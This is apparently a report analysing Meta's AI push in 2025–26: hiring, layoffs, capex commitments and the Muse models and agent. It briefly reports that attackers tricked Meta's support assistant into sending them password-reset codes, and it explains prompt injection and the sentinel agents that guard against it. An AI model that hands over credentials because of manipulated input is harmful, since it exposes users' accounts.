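虎嗅网's summary also states that more than 200 researchers report directly to Wang. Giving each of them 15 minutes a week would take him more than 50 hours, so either "directly" is used loosely or the researchers largely manage themselves. If they all belong to TBD Lab, the lab has grown about fourfold since September 2025, and it must be getting harder to pass Zuckerberg's test of whether everyone can hold the whole project in their head.

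Applied AI is separate from MSL, although its job is to help make Wang's models competitive. Maher Saba, a former vice-president of Meta's virtual-reality division, leads it and reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. Its headcount is therefore not evidence that MSL grew. The figure of 7,000 also seems to include people who went elsewhere. Tronco (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*, places all 7,000 in Applied AI, but BNN Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026), a Reuters story, describes them as moving to several "new initiatives".

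### Do teams of stars work?

The case for talent density rests mostly on argument and the opinions of people who run AI labs. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites research against it, a 2011 study of Wall Street analysts in the journal *Organization Science*. Boris Groysberg, Jeffrey Polzer and Hillary Anger Elfenbein studied the research departments of investment banks, whose analysts study companies and advise clients on which shares to buy. They compared departments with different proportions of star analysts, controlling statistically for individual performance, department size and the bank's prestige.

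Departments did better with some stars than with none. But each additional star helped less, and beyond a certain proportion, more stars made the department slightly worse. The effect was stronger when the stars were concentrated in a few sectors of the economy. The researchers thought analysts with similar expertise probably had more trouble working together.

Some of this applies closely to TBD Lab. Its researchers have similar expertise and all work on the same few models. An analyst can publish a good report on an airline while quarrelling with the colleague who covers banks, but two researchers who disagree about how to train a model have to settle it, because the lab can do only so many large training runs. News reports of individual pay packages also made it possible to rank the recruits by pay, which can't have helped those who cared about status.

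The study is only limited evidence about Meta's lab. It held individual performance constant, so it measured the effect of having more high-status people on a team and is not evidence that more capable people do worse work. Meta was trying to hire capable people, though it had to judge ability partly by reputation. The banks also chose whom to hire, so departments with many stars may have differed from the others in ways that the controls missed. Finally, the study doesn't show how many stars would be too many for a lab of 50 people who share tens of thousands of chips.

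Muse doesn't settle the matter either. Wang said the small team worked well because it kept the product coherent, but a small team of merely good engineers would have had that advantage too. Meta changed the team's size, the quality of its researchers and its supply of computing power at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Layoffs and the plan for smaller teams

In 2026 Meta's leaders tried to apply something like talent density to the whole company. Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), revealed the plan, called Project OT for "Organization Transformation". Paul drew on scores of internal documents and recordings and on interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Zuckerberg and his senior staff came up with the plan in January at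 his compound in Hawaii. AI agents would take over much of the daily work, supervised by small "talent-dense" groups of employees.

Gergely Orosz (2026) quotes the investigation at length in *The Pulse*, an issue of his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Many teams would shrink by as much as 60% through layoffs and transfers. Meta planned one round of layoffs for May and another for November, and its human resources staff expected the two rounds to exceed the cuts of 2022 and 2023, which had removed a quarter of the workforce. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first round, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second.

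The published evidence suggests that the plan did not come from Wang's memo, despite the phrase "talent-dense". Reuters reported that two other executives, Alex Schultz and Naomi Gleit, had visited Asia in 2025 and admired start-ups there that had organised themselves around AI. The reasoning also differed. A research lab can do better with fewer people because its researchers compete for chips, whereas Project OT depended on AI agents doing the work of the people who left. In the first half of 2026, the agents could not do enough of that work. The Next Web gives this as the reason Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan, while Orosz puts more weight on staff anger. Reuters' summary mentions both.

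Meta went ahead with the May round, laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and scrapping plans to fill 6,000 open positions. The cuts disproportionately affected managers, according to Tronco. Management said that a flatter company would decide faster and have less bureaucracy, and that the savings would help pay for AI. Together, the layoffs and the 7,000 transfers affected about 15,000 of roughly 78,000 people, consistent with the figure of about 20% in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

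In July, 26 employees sued Meta in a federal court in California. According to Fortune (2026), they allege that Meta used AI systems and records of each person's keystrokes and AI use to choose whom to lay off, and that this disproportionately affected people on medical, parental or family leave. The claim is plausible because people on leave would record less activity, but it remains an allegation.

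### The revolt in Applied AI

Many of the transferred engineers ended up writing puzzles and coding problems to train and test AI models. Zuckerberg explained why at an internal meeting in April, saying in leaked audio described by The Free Press Journal that Meta's own engineers had "significantly higher" intelligence, presumably than the contractors who usually do this work. He was applying his belief in exceptional people to data labelling, which had mostly relied on large numbers of workers. Scale AI already supplied Meta with such data.

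Meta had traditionally let engineers choose their teams, but these transfers were compulsory, according to an internal memo seen by Reuters, and people began calling themselves draftees. Orosz estimated that one in every five or six of Meta's engineers might be labelling data full time. "It's literally the gulag," one employee told Wired. In June somebody interrupted a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult a senior executive.

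Employees had other grievances. More than 1,600 signed a petition against software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse clicks as training data, and Meta then let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. Others used AI tools just to be seen using them, having learned that it would count in their performance reviews. The teams that had lost employees to transfers struggled too. On 30 May attackers took over a number of Instagram accounts, reportedly by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into sending them password-reset codes. The Next Web blames the transfers for leaving the security teams unprepared, though fully staffed teams might also have missed such a flaw.

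Executives largely agreed with the anonymous complaints, which on their own might have exaggerated how widespread the discontent was. Bosworth, to whom Applied AI reports, told staff that the reorganisation had been "atrocious" and that morale was close to the worst he had seen in 20 years. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, spoke of the "insanity of this company".

On 12 June Zuckerberg sent a memo to all staff. "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more," he wrote, according to BNN Bloomberg. He repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, promised to look for new roles for people who had gone into AI training, and raised the budgets for team events. He also argued that the transfers had let Meta shrink its teams knowing that it could send some people back if it had cut too far. That is a reasonable argument for moving 7,000 people, but it does not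 apply to the 8,000 who had lost their jobs.

Zuckerberg also agreed to reduce the number of people under each manager, which had reportedly reached 50 in Applied AI. TBD Lab had used a flat structure for researchers whom Zuckerberg had picked himself and who wanted to be there, while Applied AI used one for thousands of people in unfamiliar jobs, who needed much more help from managers. By September, Tronco reports, the unit was inviting some of its engineers to become managers again.

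## What was the $100 billion commitment, and what did the CFO warn about?

Computing power for the new lab cost more than its researchers, even with what Zuckerberg paid them. Meta had to order much of the computing power before the lab had finished a model.

### The decision at the end of 2025

Meta warned investors of a jump in spending about two months before the conversation that Zuckerberg remembers. He and Li spoke to analysts on 29 October 2025, during Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," Zuckerberg said, and the shares plunged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

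Li gave no figure for 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports that she expected capex to grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount than in 2025. Capex rose by about $33 billion in 2025, from $39.2 billion to $72.2 billion, so a larger increase would take it past $105 billion. Investors could estimate a total above $100 billion before Zuckerberg talked with Wang. Meta was still settling its capacity plans for 2026, so it could still have made a real decision in November or December.

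Zuckerberg recalled asking, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" Published accounts of Wang's answer contradict each other. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) relies on a Bloomberg report in which Wang said it was not clear at all that it would. In a Chinese retelling by 华尔街见闻, *亚历山大王首次自曝：Muse Wonder搞砸了，Meta就会直接破产！*, Wang says yes and Zuckerberg signs the cheque without hesitating.

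Bloomberg's version is much more believable. The Chinese article is written as a thriller, while Bloomberg's account fits something else Wang said in the interview. He told Collison that companies make decisions of this size "long before there's proof points" (Wallace, 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*). He called this "the opposite of Lean Startup", a popular method in which a new company tries a cheap version of its product on customers before spending much. However, Wang may have said "not clear at all" only to Collison in 2026, and sounded more confident when his boss asked him in 2025.

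Meta has not published a list of what the lab had trained by December, but the release dates narrow it down. Muse Spark, the lab's first model, came out on 8 April 2026. Wang says a frontier model takes many months, so work on Spark was probably well under way in December. The lab would have had results from smaller trial models and perhaps an unfinished Spark. Muse Wonder was still more than nine months away. Zuckerberg presumably meant finished models when he said "we haven't seen the models yet".

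### Li's warning

Wang said he heard a version of the same question from Li at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of the year. "Susan pulled me aside many times," Witman quotes him as saying. He recalled her telling him that "this model has to work" and that if it was good, "it's all good. We're great." He also remembered her warning that if this didn't work, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

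All of this is Wang's recollection of private conversations, and Li does not appear to have confirmed or disputed it in public. Zuckerberg gave it some support when he told Wang that Li had scared him a little, according to Dina. Zuckerberg is hardly an independent witness, but Wang was not the only person who remembered Li as worried. The repetitions sound as much like Wang's way of talking as Li's, and ten months later he probably did not remember her exact words.

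Reuters reported that Zuckerberg and his senior staff planned Project OT, a scheme to shrink many of Meta's teams, at his compound in Hawaii in January 2026, which doesn't quite match Wang's date for the retreat. There may have been two gatherings a few weeks apart. If there was only one, Wang has its date slightly wrong, and executives discussed how to manage with far fewer employees at the same retreat where Li told Wang that the model had to work.

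It isn't obvious which model she meant. The Chinese retelling assumes Muse Wonder, which is plausible because the interview took place on the day that model was released. But when she gave the warning, the next model due was Muse Spark, and investors would judge the new lab by that one first. She may also have meant the whole series, since $100 billion of equipment is more than one model needs.

In Wang's telling, Li was concerned about the quality of the model, which was his responsibility, and did not ask him to stop the spending. Her warning reads more like pressure on him than an objection to the purchase. It is also compatible with her public role. Within weeks, Meta forecast in its chief financial officer's outlook that capex would rise by at least 59%.

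Li had been Collison's guest on the same podcast in June 2025, the month in which Meta announced MSL. The chapter list of Cheeky Pint's *Meta CFO Susan Li on headcount vs. GPU allocation* shows how the conversation framed her work. About five minutes went to financial forecasting and capital allocation, and 47 seconds to the return on Meta's "portfolio of bets". Another chapter covered the difficulty of dividing budgets between computing power and staff. That is the choice Meta faced a few months later on a much larger scale, when it cut jobs and bought more chips. Collison also asked about the story behind some "free cash flow" hats. (Meta's free cash flow has since turned negative.)

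Soon after the Hawaii gathering, analysts publicly asked a question similar to Li's. On the January 2026 earnings call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what return Meta would earn on its invested capital over three, five and ten years, according to Deep News' *Full Transcript*. Dina writes that when Zuckerberg was asked in April how soon the spending would pay off, he called it "a very technical question".

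### What was the $100 billion?

Zuckerberg put the figure at "like, I don't know, like $100 billion, $200 billion", which is too loose to treat as a budget. The obvious comparison is Meta's 2026 capex forecast, which the company raised three times after January.

| Forecast given in | Capex expected in 2026 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No figure; a "notably larger" increase than in 2025 | – |
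| January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion |

Meta gave the January range with its results for 2025, and Meta (2026) gave the July range and the April range it replaced. The October range comes from *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). All four fall within Zuckerberg's loose range, and the midpoint of the latest range is almost double Meta's 2025 capex.

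One year's capex is therefore the simplest reading of the cheque. But a cheque is a promise to pay, so it could also refer to Meta's contractual commitments. These stood at $131.05 billion at the end of 2025, according to *full demo meta*, an annotated reading of Meta's annual report on an obscure web page. By 31 March 2026 Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable commitments, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its quarterly accounts. If the two figures cover the same things, Meta's commitments rose by a net $107 billion in three months. This is the closest thing in the accounts to a $100 billion cheque written shortly after the Hawaii gathering. The match may be a coincidence, and the total includes consumer hardware as well as servers and rented cloud capacity.

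Neither candidate supports the headline on Dina's article, which said Meta was spending $200 billion. The article's opening says Meta had "committed" the money. Meta's capex was $50.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $34.9 billion in the third quarter, or $85.8 billion in the nine months before the interview. Adding all of 2025 brings the total to only $158 billion, some of which went on equipment that Meta would have needed for its existing apps anyway.

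Meta will probably have spent more than $200 billion over the two years by the end of December. But it has to spend $49 billion in the last quarter, about 40% more than in the third, to reach even the bottom of its October forecast, and $59 billion to reach the top.

The $100 billion figure is more than Meta had spent but less than it had promised to spend. Besides the $237.67 billion of commitments, Meta had signed leases worth about $182.88 billion that had not yet begun on 31 March. Most were for data centres, with start dates as late as 2036 and terms of up to 30 years. Together, the commitments and leases total $420.55 billion.

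Dina reports that a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found about $420 billion of "off-balance-sheet debt" at Meta, and adds that Meta has disclosed no total comparable to the $811 billion of future spending that Alphabet, Google's parent, reported in June. But Meta's own note contains the two numbers, which Nikkei very likely added together. "Debt" is a loose word for them, because Meta has promised to pay for buildings, machines and services it has mostly not yet received, over months to decades, rather than borrowed the money. The promises still matter a great deal to anyone asking what happens if the models fail, because Meta cannot simply withdraw from them.

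### What the money buys

Wallace reports that Zuckerberg told Collison a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, plus about $15 billion a year to run. At those prices, $100 billion buys about two gigawatts and $200 billion buys between three and four.

Meta has two flagship sites. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a cluster of about one gigawatt that Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 and planned to bring into service in 2026. Meta designed Hyperion, in Louisiana, to grow to five gigawatts over several years. At the prices Zuckerberg gave, a complete Hyperion would cost $250 billion to $300 billion, which is more than even the upper end of the commitment.

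A large part of the commitments is for computing capacity that Meta rents from other companies' clouds, so Zuckerberg oversimplified a little when he described Meta to Collison as "a full-stack tech company" that builds its own data centres, chips and low-level infrastructure. Renting is quicker than building, and a company that believes it is late may not be able to wait for the Louisiana data centre.

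### How Meta pays for it

Most of the cash still comes from advertising. Meta's operations generated $64.1 billion in the first half of 2026, more than its capex over the same period. It spent nothing on share buybacks in those six months, down from $22.9 billion a year earlier. That saving was slightly larger than the $20 billion increase in capex, so shareholders in effect funded the increase.

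Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, raising its long-term debt to $83.7 billion from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025. It did not need all the money immediately, and its cash and securities rose to $90.3 billion. In its notes on the July earnings call, the broker Longport describes Meta as preferring cheap long-term funding for long-lived assets. Borrowing early also protects Meta in case lenders become less generous after a disappointing model.

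Other investors own part of the construction. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture for Hyperion with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, whose funds own 80% of it. The venture pays about $27 billion for buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, but not for the chips. Meta rents the site. Because Meta does not control the venture, the venture's borrowing stays off Meta's balance sheet. In July 2026 Meta announced another venture, with BlackRock, to develop a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

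Whether a cost counts as capex also depends on the type of contract. A finance lease is close to buying something on credit, and Meta includes the principal repayments in its capex. Rent under an ordinary operating lease is a running expense, and so are most payments for cloud services. Meta could therefore keep its capex forecast unchanged and still commit to far more AI spending.

Meta's first lease on the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana lasts only four years, with options to renew, but Meta still bears a good part of the risk that the site will be hard to sell if it leaves. It gave the venture a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that period and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the investors, up to a limit.

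### What failure would do to the accounts

In January 2025 Meta raised the estimated useful life of certain servers and network equipment to five and a half years. It uses straight-line depreciation, with equal charges every year, so $100 billion of such servers, all bought on the same day, would reduce profit by

$100 billion ÷ 5.5 = $18.2 billion a year

That equals 22% of Meta's operating income in 2025, and only a good model would bring in new income to set against it.

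A real data centre would cost Meta less per year than this, because buildings last much longer than servers. If Meta spent $60 billion of the $100 billion on servers and $40 billion on buildings with an assumed life of 25 years, the yearly charge would be $10.9 billion for the servers plus $1.6 billion for the buildings, or $12.5 billion.

The useful life is an estimate, and changing it changes profit but not cash flow. Meta expected the longer life to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. If newer chips made the $100 billion of servers obsolete after three years instead, yearly depreciation would be $33.3 billion. If Meta kept to its schedule for two years and then had to write the servers off, it would immediately lose their remaining book value of $63.6 billion, equal to three-quarters of its 2025 operating income.

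One poor model probably wouldn't cause such a write-off, since Meta could still use the chips to choose posts and advertisements. Depreciation is more likely to reduce profits gradually. Depreciation and amortisation (a similar charge on assets such as patents) was 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before. Meta's property and equipment grew by $49 billion over those six months, and equipment doesn't start to depreciate until it is in use.

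Running costs are extra, though their size is hard to determine. One gigawatt used continuously for a year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.7 billion, a small fraction of Zuckerberg's $15 billion. His figure may already include wear on the chips, in which case adding depreciation would count that cost twice.

Li's reported words don't go as far as the headline on 华尔街见闻, which claims the bet could have bankrupted Meta. "Very, very bad in financial terms" describes the danger well enough. At the end of June Meta's cash and securities exceeded its long-term debt by more than $6 billion, and advertising brings in over $50 billion a quarter. Meta could lose the entire $100 billion and keep operating, though with badly damaged profits and a much lower share price. The $420 billion of leases and commitments makes its finances less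 secure, but those payments are due over many years.

### The case for betting anyway

People usually defend large technology bets by arguing that a few successes make up for many failures. Wang takes this view of research, and Meta has invested the same way. It spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, a virtual world that few people wanted to visit. Reality Labs, the division responsible, lost another $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and Meta remained very profitable.

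That record supports the bet only up to a point. A portfolio of bets protects a company when each one is small and the failures are unrelated. *full demo meta* calculates that the midpoint of the January forecast equaled 108% of the cash Meta's operations generated in 2025, and a company can make only one bet of that size, perhaps two. Zuckerberg was also confident about the metaverse, another expensive idea.

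Zuckerberg has usually justified the spending by pointing to the risk of being late. On stage with Collison at Stripe's 2025 conference, he said that even if AI turned out to be a bubble that took longer to build out, it was "not necessarily the end of the world". He admitted that a delay would be expensive and said that "when you're spending $65–$70 billion in CapEx a year", you would like the technology to arrive on time, according to Stripe. Meta's annual capital spending has since doubled, which makes a delay more expensive.

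Computing power also keeps some value if the models disappoint. Meta can use it to improve its advertising, a fallback that a company selling only AI models doesn't have. Meta can also rent it out, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do through their cloud businesses, though it had no such business when it made the decision. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Meta was building one and was considering selling raw computing capacity as well. Wallace writes that Zuckerberg confirmed the cloud plans weeks later. The timing suggests that resale was more of an afterthought than part of the original case, though it could still be worth a lot of money.

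Since Facebook's iPhone app appeared in 2008, Meta has depended on Apple and Google to reach people on their phones. Some of the resulting conflicts with Apple were Meta's own fault. In 2019 Apple shut down a Facebook "research" app that paid users, some of them teenagers, up to $20 a month for broad access to the data on their phones. The costliest conflict came in 2021, when Apple began letting iPhone users block apps from tracking them. Meta later estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

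Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that building services "constrained by what Apple will let us build" had been one of his formative experiences. Wallace suggests this may explain why he wants to own every layer of Meta's AI. Zuckerberg gave Collison a milder explanation, saying that ownership was "less about wanting to own a platform for its own sake" than about being able to build the best products.

The lesson from Apple applies well to models. If Meta built Muse on a model rented from OpenAI or Google, a competitor could raise the price, change the rules or keep the best version for its own assistant. But owning a model doesn't reduce Meta's existing dependence on Apple. People still install Muse from the App Store, and Apple still decides what an app may do on an iPhone. Meta would need its own devices to escape that, which is presumably one reason Zuckerberg cares so much about smart glasses.

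The sums don't match well either. Five and a half years of losses like the one in 2022 would total $55 billion, less than half of one year's capex at the 2026 rate. Fear of another Apple can explain why Zuckerberg wanted his own model, but to justify this much equipment, he also needed to expect large new profits from the equipment.

### How likely did success have to be?

A simple formula shows how these arguments fit together. Let C be the cost of the bet, V the value of success and R the value left after failure, all in today's money. If p is the probability of success, the bet pays V with probability p and R otherwise. It breaks even when

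pV + (1 − p)R = C

and solving for p gives

p = (C − R)/(V − R)

The formula makes sense when V > C > R. The numerator is what Meta loses if it fails, and the denominator is the difference in value between succeeding and failing.

The numbers in this table are invented. The assumed cost is $150 billion, and the assumed value of success is $400 billion, or nearly five years of Meta's 2025 operating income.

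| Value left after failure (R) | Break-even probability (p) |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 17% |
| $60 billion | 26% |
| $20 billion | 34% |
| $0 | 38% |

On these assumptions, Zuckerberg didn't need to think success was likely, and uncertainty alone doesn't make the decision reckless. "Not clear at all" would have been a good enough answer from Wang, as long as he thought the chance of success was better than about one in three.

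The result depends heavily on V, though, and nobody knew V. If success were worth only $200 billion and failure left $60 billion, the required probability would rise to 64%. A good model might well be worth less than Zuckerberg hoped if several competitors had equally good ones and users could switch easily.

The formula treats a dollar lost as no more painful than a dollar gained, which is reasonable for someone who makes many similar bets but less so for a company making one enormous bet. Li's warning was about that kind of pain. The formula also assumes that Meta must place the whole bet at once. In practice, Meta orders equipment in stages and can slow down after a bad result, which makes betting more attractive, though each contract it cannot cancel reduces that flexibility.

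### If everybody cuts back at once

If Meta can reuse or sell its computing power, that sets a minimum for R, but how reliable that minimum is depends on why the bet fails.

The most obvious danger at the end of 2025, after Llama 4, was that Meta's models would be poor while everyone else's were excellent, and this seems to be what worried Li. In that case, other companies would be short of chips and Meta would have plenty to rent out. Gerut reports that Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure, and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Meta accounts for about 18% of the 2026 total. Its rivals might dislike renting from it, but a growing market of that size could absorb a lot of spare capacity.

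If AI in general earned less than its buyers expected and they all cut their spending by a third from the 2026 level, demand would fall by about $260 billion, nearly twice Meta's capex for the year. Meta would then be trying to rent out its machines at the same time as other companies. Specialised chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out, so Meta could not wait several years for prices to recover.

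The International Monetary Fund calls this kind of problem "wrong-way risk". It used the term in October 2026 for the revenue commitments behind AI deals because, Dina explains, the promised revenue is likely to fail at the same time as the investment. Meta's guarantee on the Hyperion site carries a similar risk. Meta is most likely to want to leave when computing power is cheap and plentiful, which is also when the site would be worth least and the payment to the investors would be largest.

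In the invented example, R might be $100 billion if Meta failed alone and $20 billion if the whole market slumped. If both kinds of failure were equally likely, R would average $60 billion and the break-even probability would be 26%, compared with 17% if only the first kind were considered. The bet could still be good at 26%, but resale would be a much smaller part of the reason.

Advertising is the best reason to think that R would not fall to zero. Shops could keep advertising on Instagram even if demand for AI models slumped, and Meta would still use chips to decide who sees which advertisement. But Meta planned Hyperion for training and running very large models, and much of its five gigawatts of capacity would go unused if Meta needed it only for advertising.

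## Did the models turn out good enough?

Li's condition, as Wang recalled it, was only that the model had to be good, and she doesn't seem to have named a score. A model can do well on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, and still be frustrating to use. Meta needed a respectable ranking, which investors would notice, and a model reliable enough for ordinary people to trust with their shopping and email. By October 2026 it had a reasonable claim to both, but it never had the best model overall, and its ranking slipped within weeks.

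### Muse Spark

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. Some writers give the date as July, probably because they confuse the model with an update, Muse Spark 1.1. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, treated the release as an indicator of how Zuckerberg's whole AI push was going.

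Muse Spark accepted images as well as text, reasoned in steps and could use software tools. According to *Life After Llama*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, the model led some tests of health knowledge and image understanding. It fell short in coding and in agentic work, where a model plans and carries out many steps by itself, which was awkward because Meta had decided two months earlier to build a personal agent.

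Spark did better on efficiency. Meta reported that its reasoning took less than a tenth of the computing power of Llama 4 Maverick, according to VentureBeat. Some of the saving came from penalizing long reasoning during reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, so that the model learned to reach correct answers in fewer steps. A separate mode for the hardest problems, which runs several agents in parallel, scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. These are Meta's own figures, and a company launching a model naturally picks flattering ones.

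Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark's private. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include new open models, as reported in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In an October interview quoted in 凤凰网's *Meta发布“美国最强”开放权重模型* (2026), Wang said Meta usually doesn't open its strongest models, for reasons of both safety and capability.

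"Capability" presumably means that Meta did not want to give competitors its best work. Money probably mattered too, since it is hard to charge much for a model that any cloud company can download and rent out more cheaply. Meta first sold access to a model with Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

Three updates followed on 9 July, 5 August and 2 September, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported Meta's claim that version 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter rated it strong at using tools but roughly second-tier overall.

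Version 1.3 did much better. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines the results of many benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. The strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 and came third, behind two Claude models from Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only selected Meta partners could use that setting at the time. This resembled the trouble over Llama 4's Chatbot Arena score but was milder, and this time Artificial Analysis made clear which version it had tested.

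Third place was a big improvement on April, but a ranking in early September didn't last long. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that in the same week, Google and Anthropic also updated their models and OpenAI said a new one was coming soon.

Zuckerberg was less upbeat inside the company between the second and third releases. In July he reportedly told staff that AI agents had progressed more slowly than he had hoped. This is plausible because weak agents had already contributed to the failure of the harshest part of Project OT, the plan for smaller teams. It also matches Wang's later account of how badly Meta's own agent had worked for most of the year.

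### How the Muse agent works

The Muse app came out in the United States on 8 September, six days after Muse Spark 1.3. Muse is an agent, which means it carries out tasks rather than just answering questions like a chatbot. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that each user gets a virtual machine, a private, simulated computer in Meta's data centres, with a browser the user can watch. Because the machine stays on, Muse can keep working after the user puts their phone away.

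The agent needs access to people's accounts to be useful. According to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, users can connect their email, messages, Instagram and Facebook, including the tools for running a business and buying ads on those two platforms. The agent combines what it finds with what it remembers from earlier conversations. It pays for purchases through Stripe's Link.

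An agent that reads email and web pages can encounter prompt injection, which is text written to trick it, such as a hidden instruction to forward someone's passwords. Zuckerberg told Sources that separate "sentinel" agents watch what Muse receives and sends, flag suspected attacks and require the user's approval for sensitive actions. He also said he had helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal, to make the virtual machines private. "Even Meta cannot see the content that is in there," he said. That is a strong promise from a company that makes its money from personal data, but hiring Marlinspike makes it somewhat more credible.

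Wang told Collison on *Cheeky Pint* that his own Muse, which he calls Oiler, orders increasingly obscure tea for him from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg uses his as a mixed martial arts coach. Cameras in his gym film him fighting, and Muse writes a program that pulls still frames from the video. It then comments on his balance and hip position. He has only a minute between rounds, so he kept telling Muse to go faster when it took 30 seconds to reply.

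These are the habits of two very rich enthusiasts, but some reviewers liked the app too. Alex Heath, who writes Sources, tried it for several days before the launch and was impressed. Keverenge (2026) wrote in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that Android Authority had found the app "surprisingly useful in practice".

### Seven months of making it reliable

The idea came largely from OpenClaw, a personal agent that people could install on their own computers, which became popular in early 2026. Nat Friedman tried it first. After he told his agent he wanted to drink more water, it checked on him through his cameras and praised him when he drank. Friedman then got Wang to try a prompt for a psychological self-examination, which Wang said felt like three years of therapy in one conversation. In February both men wrote memos for Meta's board, and the team soon had a prototype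 to show the directors, according to 虎嗅网's translation of Wang's interview with David Senra.

The prototype had many of the final features, but it mostly didn't work. Wang said it occasionally delighted its users but let them down the rest of the time. He thought this was also why interest in OpenClaw had faded after its early peak.

Some simple arithmetic shows why agents are so prone to this. Suppose a job takes *n* steps and the agent gets each step right with probability *p*. If mistakes are independent and the agent never recovers from one, it finishes the job with probability

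*pⁿ*

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. So a model that makes one mistake in 20 steps can look clever in a demonstration and still fail at most long jobs. An improvement that users would hardly notice in a chat can make an agent usable. Real agents can recover from some mistakes by trying again, but only if the model is good enough to detect them.

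Wang's team listed more than 100 things that an ideal personal agent should do. For each one, it built a test, worked out how to train the model to do better, and set a minimum for launch and a higher standard for good performance. At every review, the team looked for the weakest items. Many checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training, passed 80 items and failed 20. A specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3 was the first to pass every item.

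The model that MSL released in April was not good enough, by Meta's own test, for the product Meta most wanted to build, and neither were the July and August updates. If Li's warning applied to the first model, the lab had fallen short and had to keep trying. It could do so because Meta was able to wait and nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

Passing the checklist is weaker evidence than it sounds. Meta wrote the items, set the minimum scores and trained the model to improve on each item, so the scores were bound to rise. But the team also watched newcomers install and use the app, and it gave different users different versions of the model and compared the results. Wang said these comparisons showed that people's experience was extremely sensitive to the model's quality.

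### How many people use it?

Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse, Osmonbekov reported. The app had been out for 43 days, so an average of about 230,000 people a day had set it up in one country. Collison cited third-party reports of the app's growth, but the 10 million figure is Meta's own count.

The 10 million figure counts people who started using Muse, and Wang told Senra that other agents had lost many of their users because they were unreliable. The number who still use Muse every week would be much more informative. Meta could probably get 10 million people to try almost anything through its other apps. But setting up an agent takes more trust than opening another free app, so the figure does show that the launch wasn't a flop.

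### "The model is the product"

Zuckerberg and Wang spent seven minutes of the October interview arguing that "the model is the product". Zuckerberg said Meta was training its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". A company that builds an app on someone else's model can change the instructions and the interface, but it has limited influence over how the model behaves when a website fails to load or a request is vague. If Meta owns the model, it can add such failures to its checklist and train the model on them.

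Zuckerberg gave vision as his main example. People use Meta's services to look at and share pictures and videos, so Wang had insisted from the start that the models be good with images. Both agreed that Meta's huge stock of image and video data had helped.

The A/B comparisons support the argument if Wang described them correctly, but the martial arts coach does not. Zuckerberg said he had done the same thing with OpenClaw "before we even had Muse working", so his favourite use did not depend on a model that Meta had built for the purpose. Owning the model may well have made the coach faster and more reliable. That is a good reason to train a model, but it doesn't show that the product could not exist without one.

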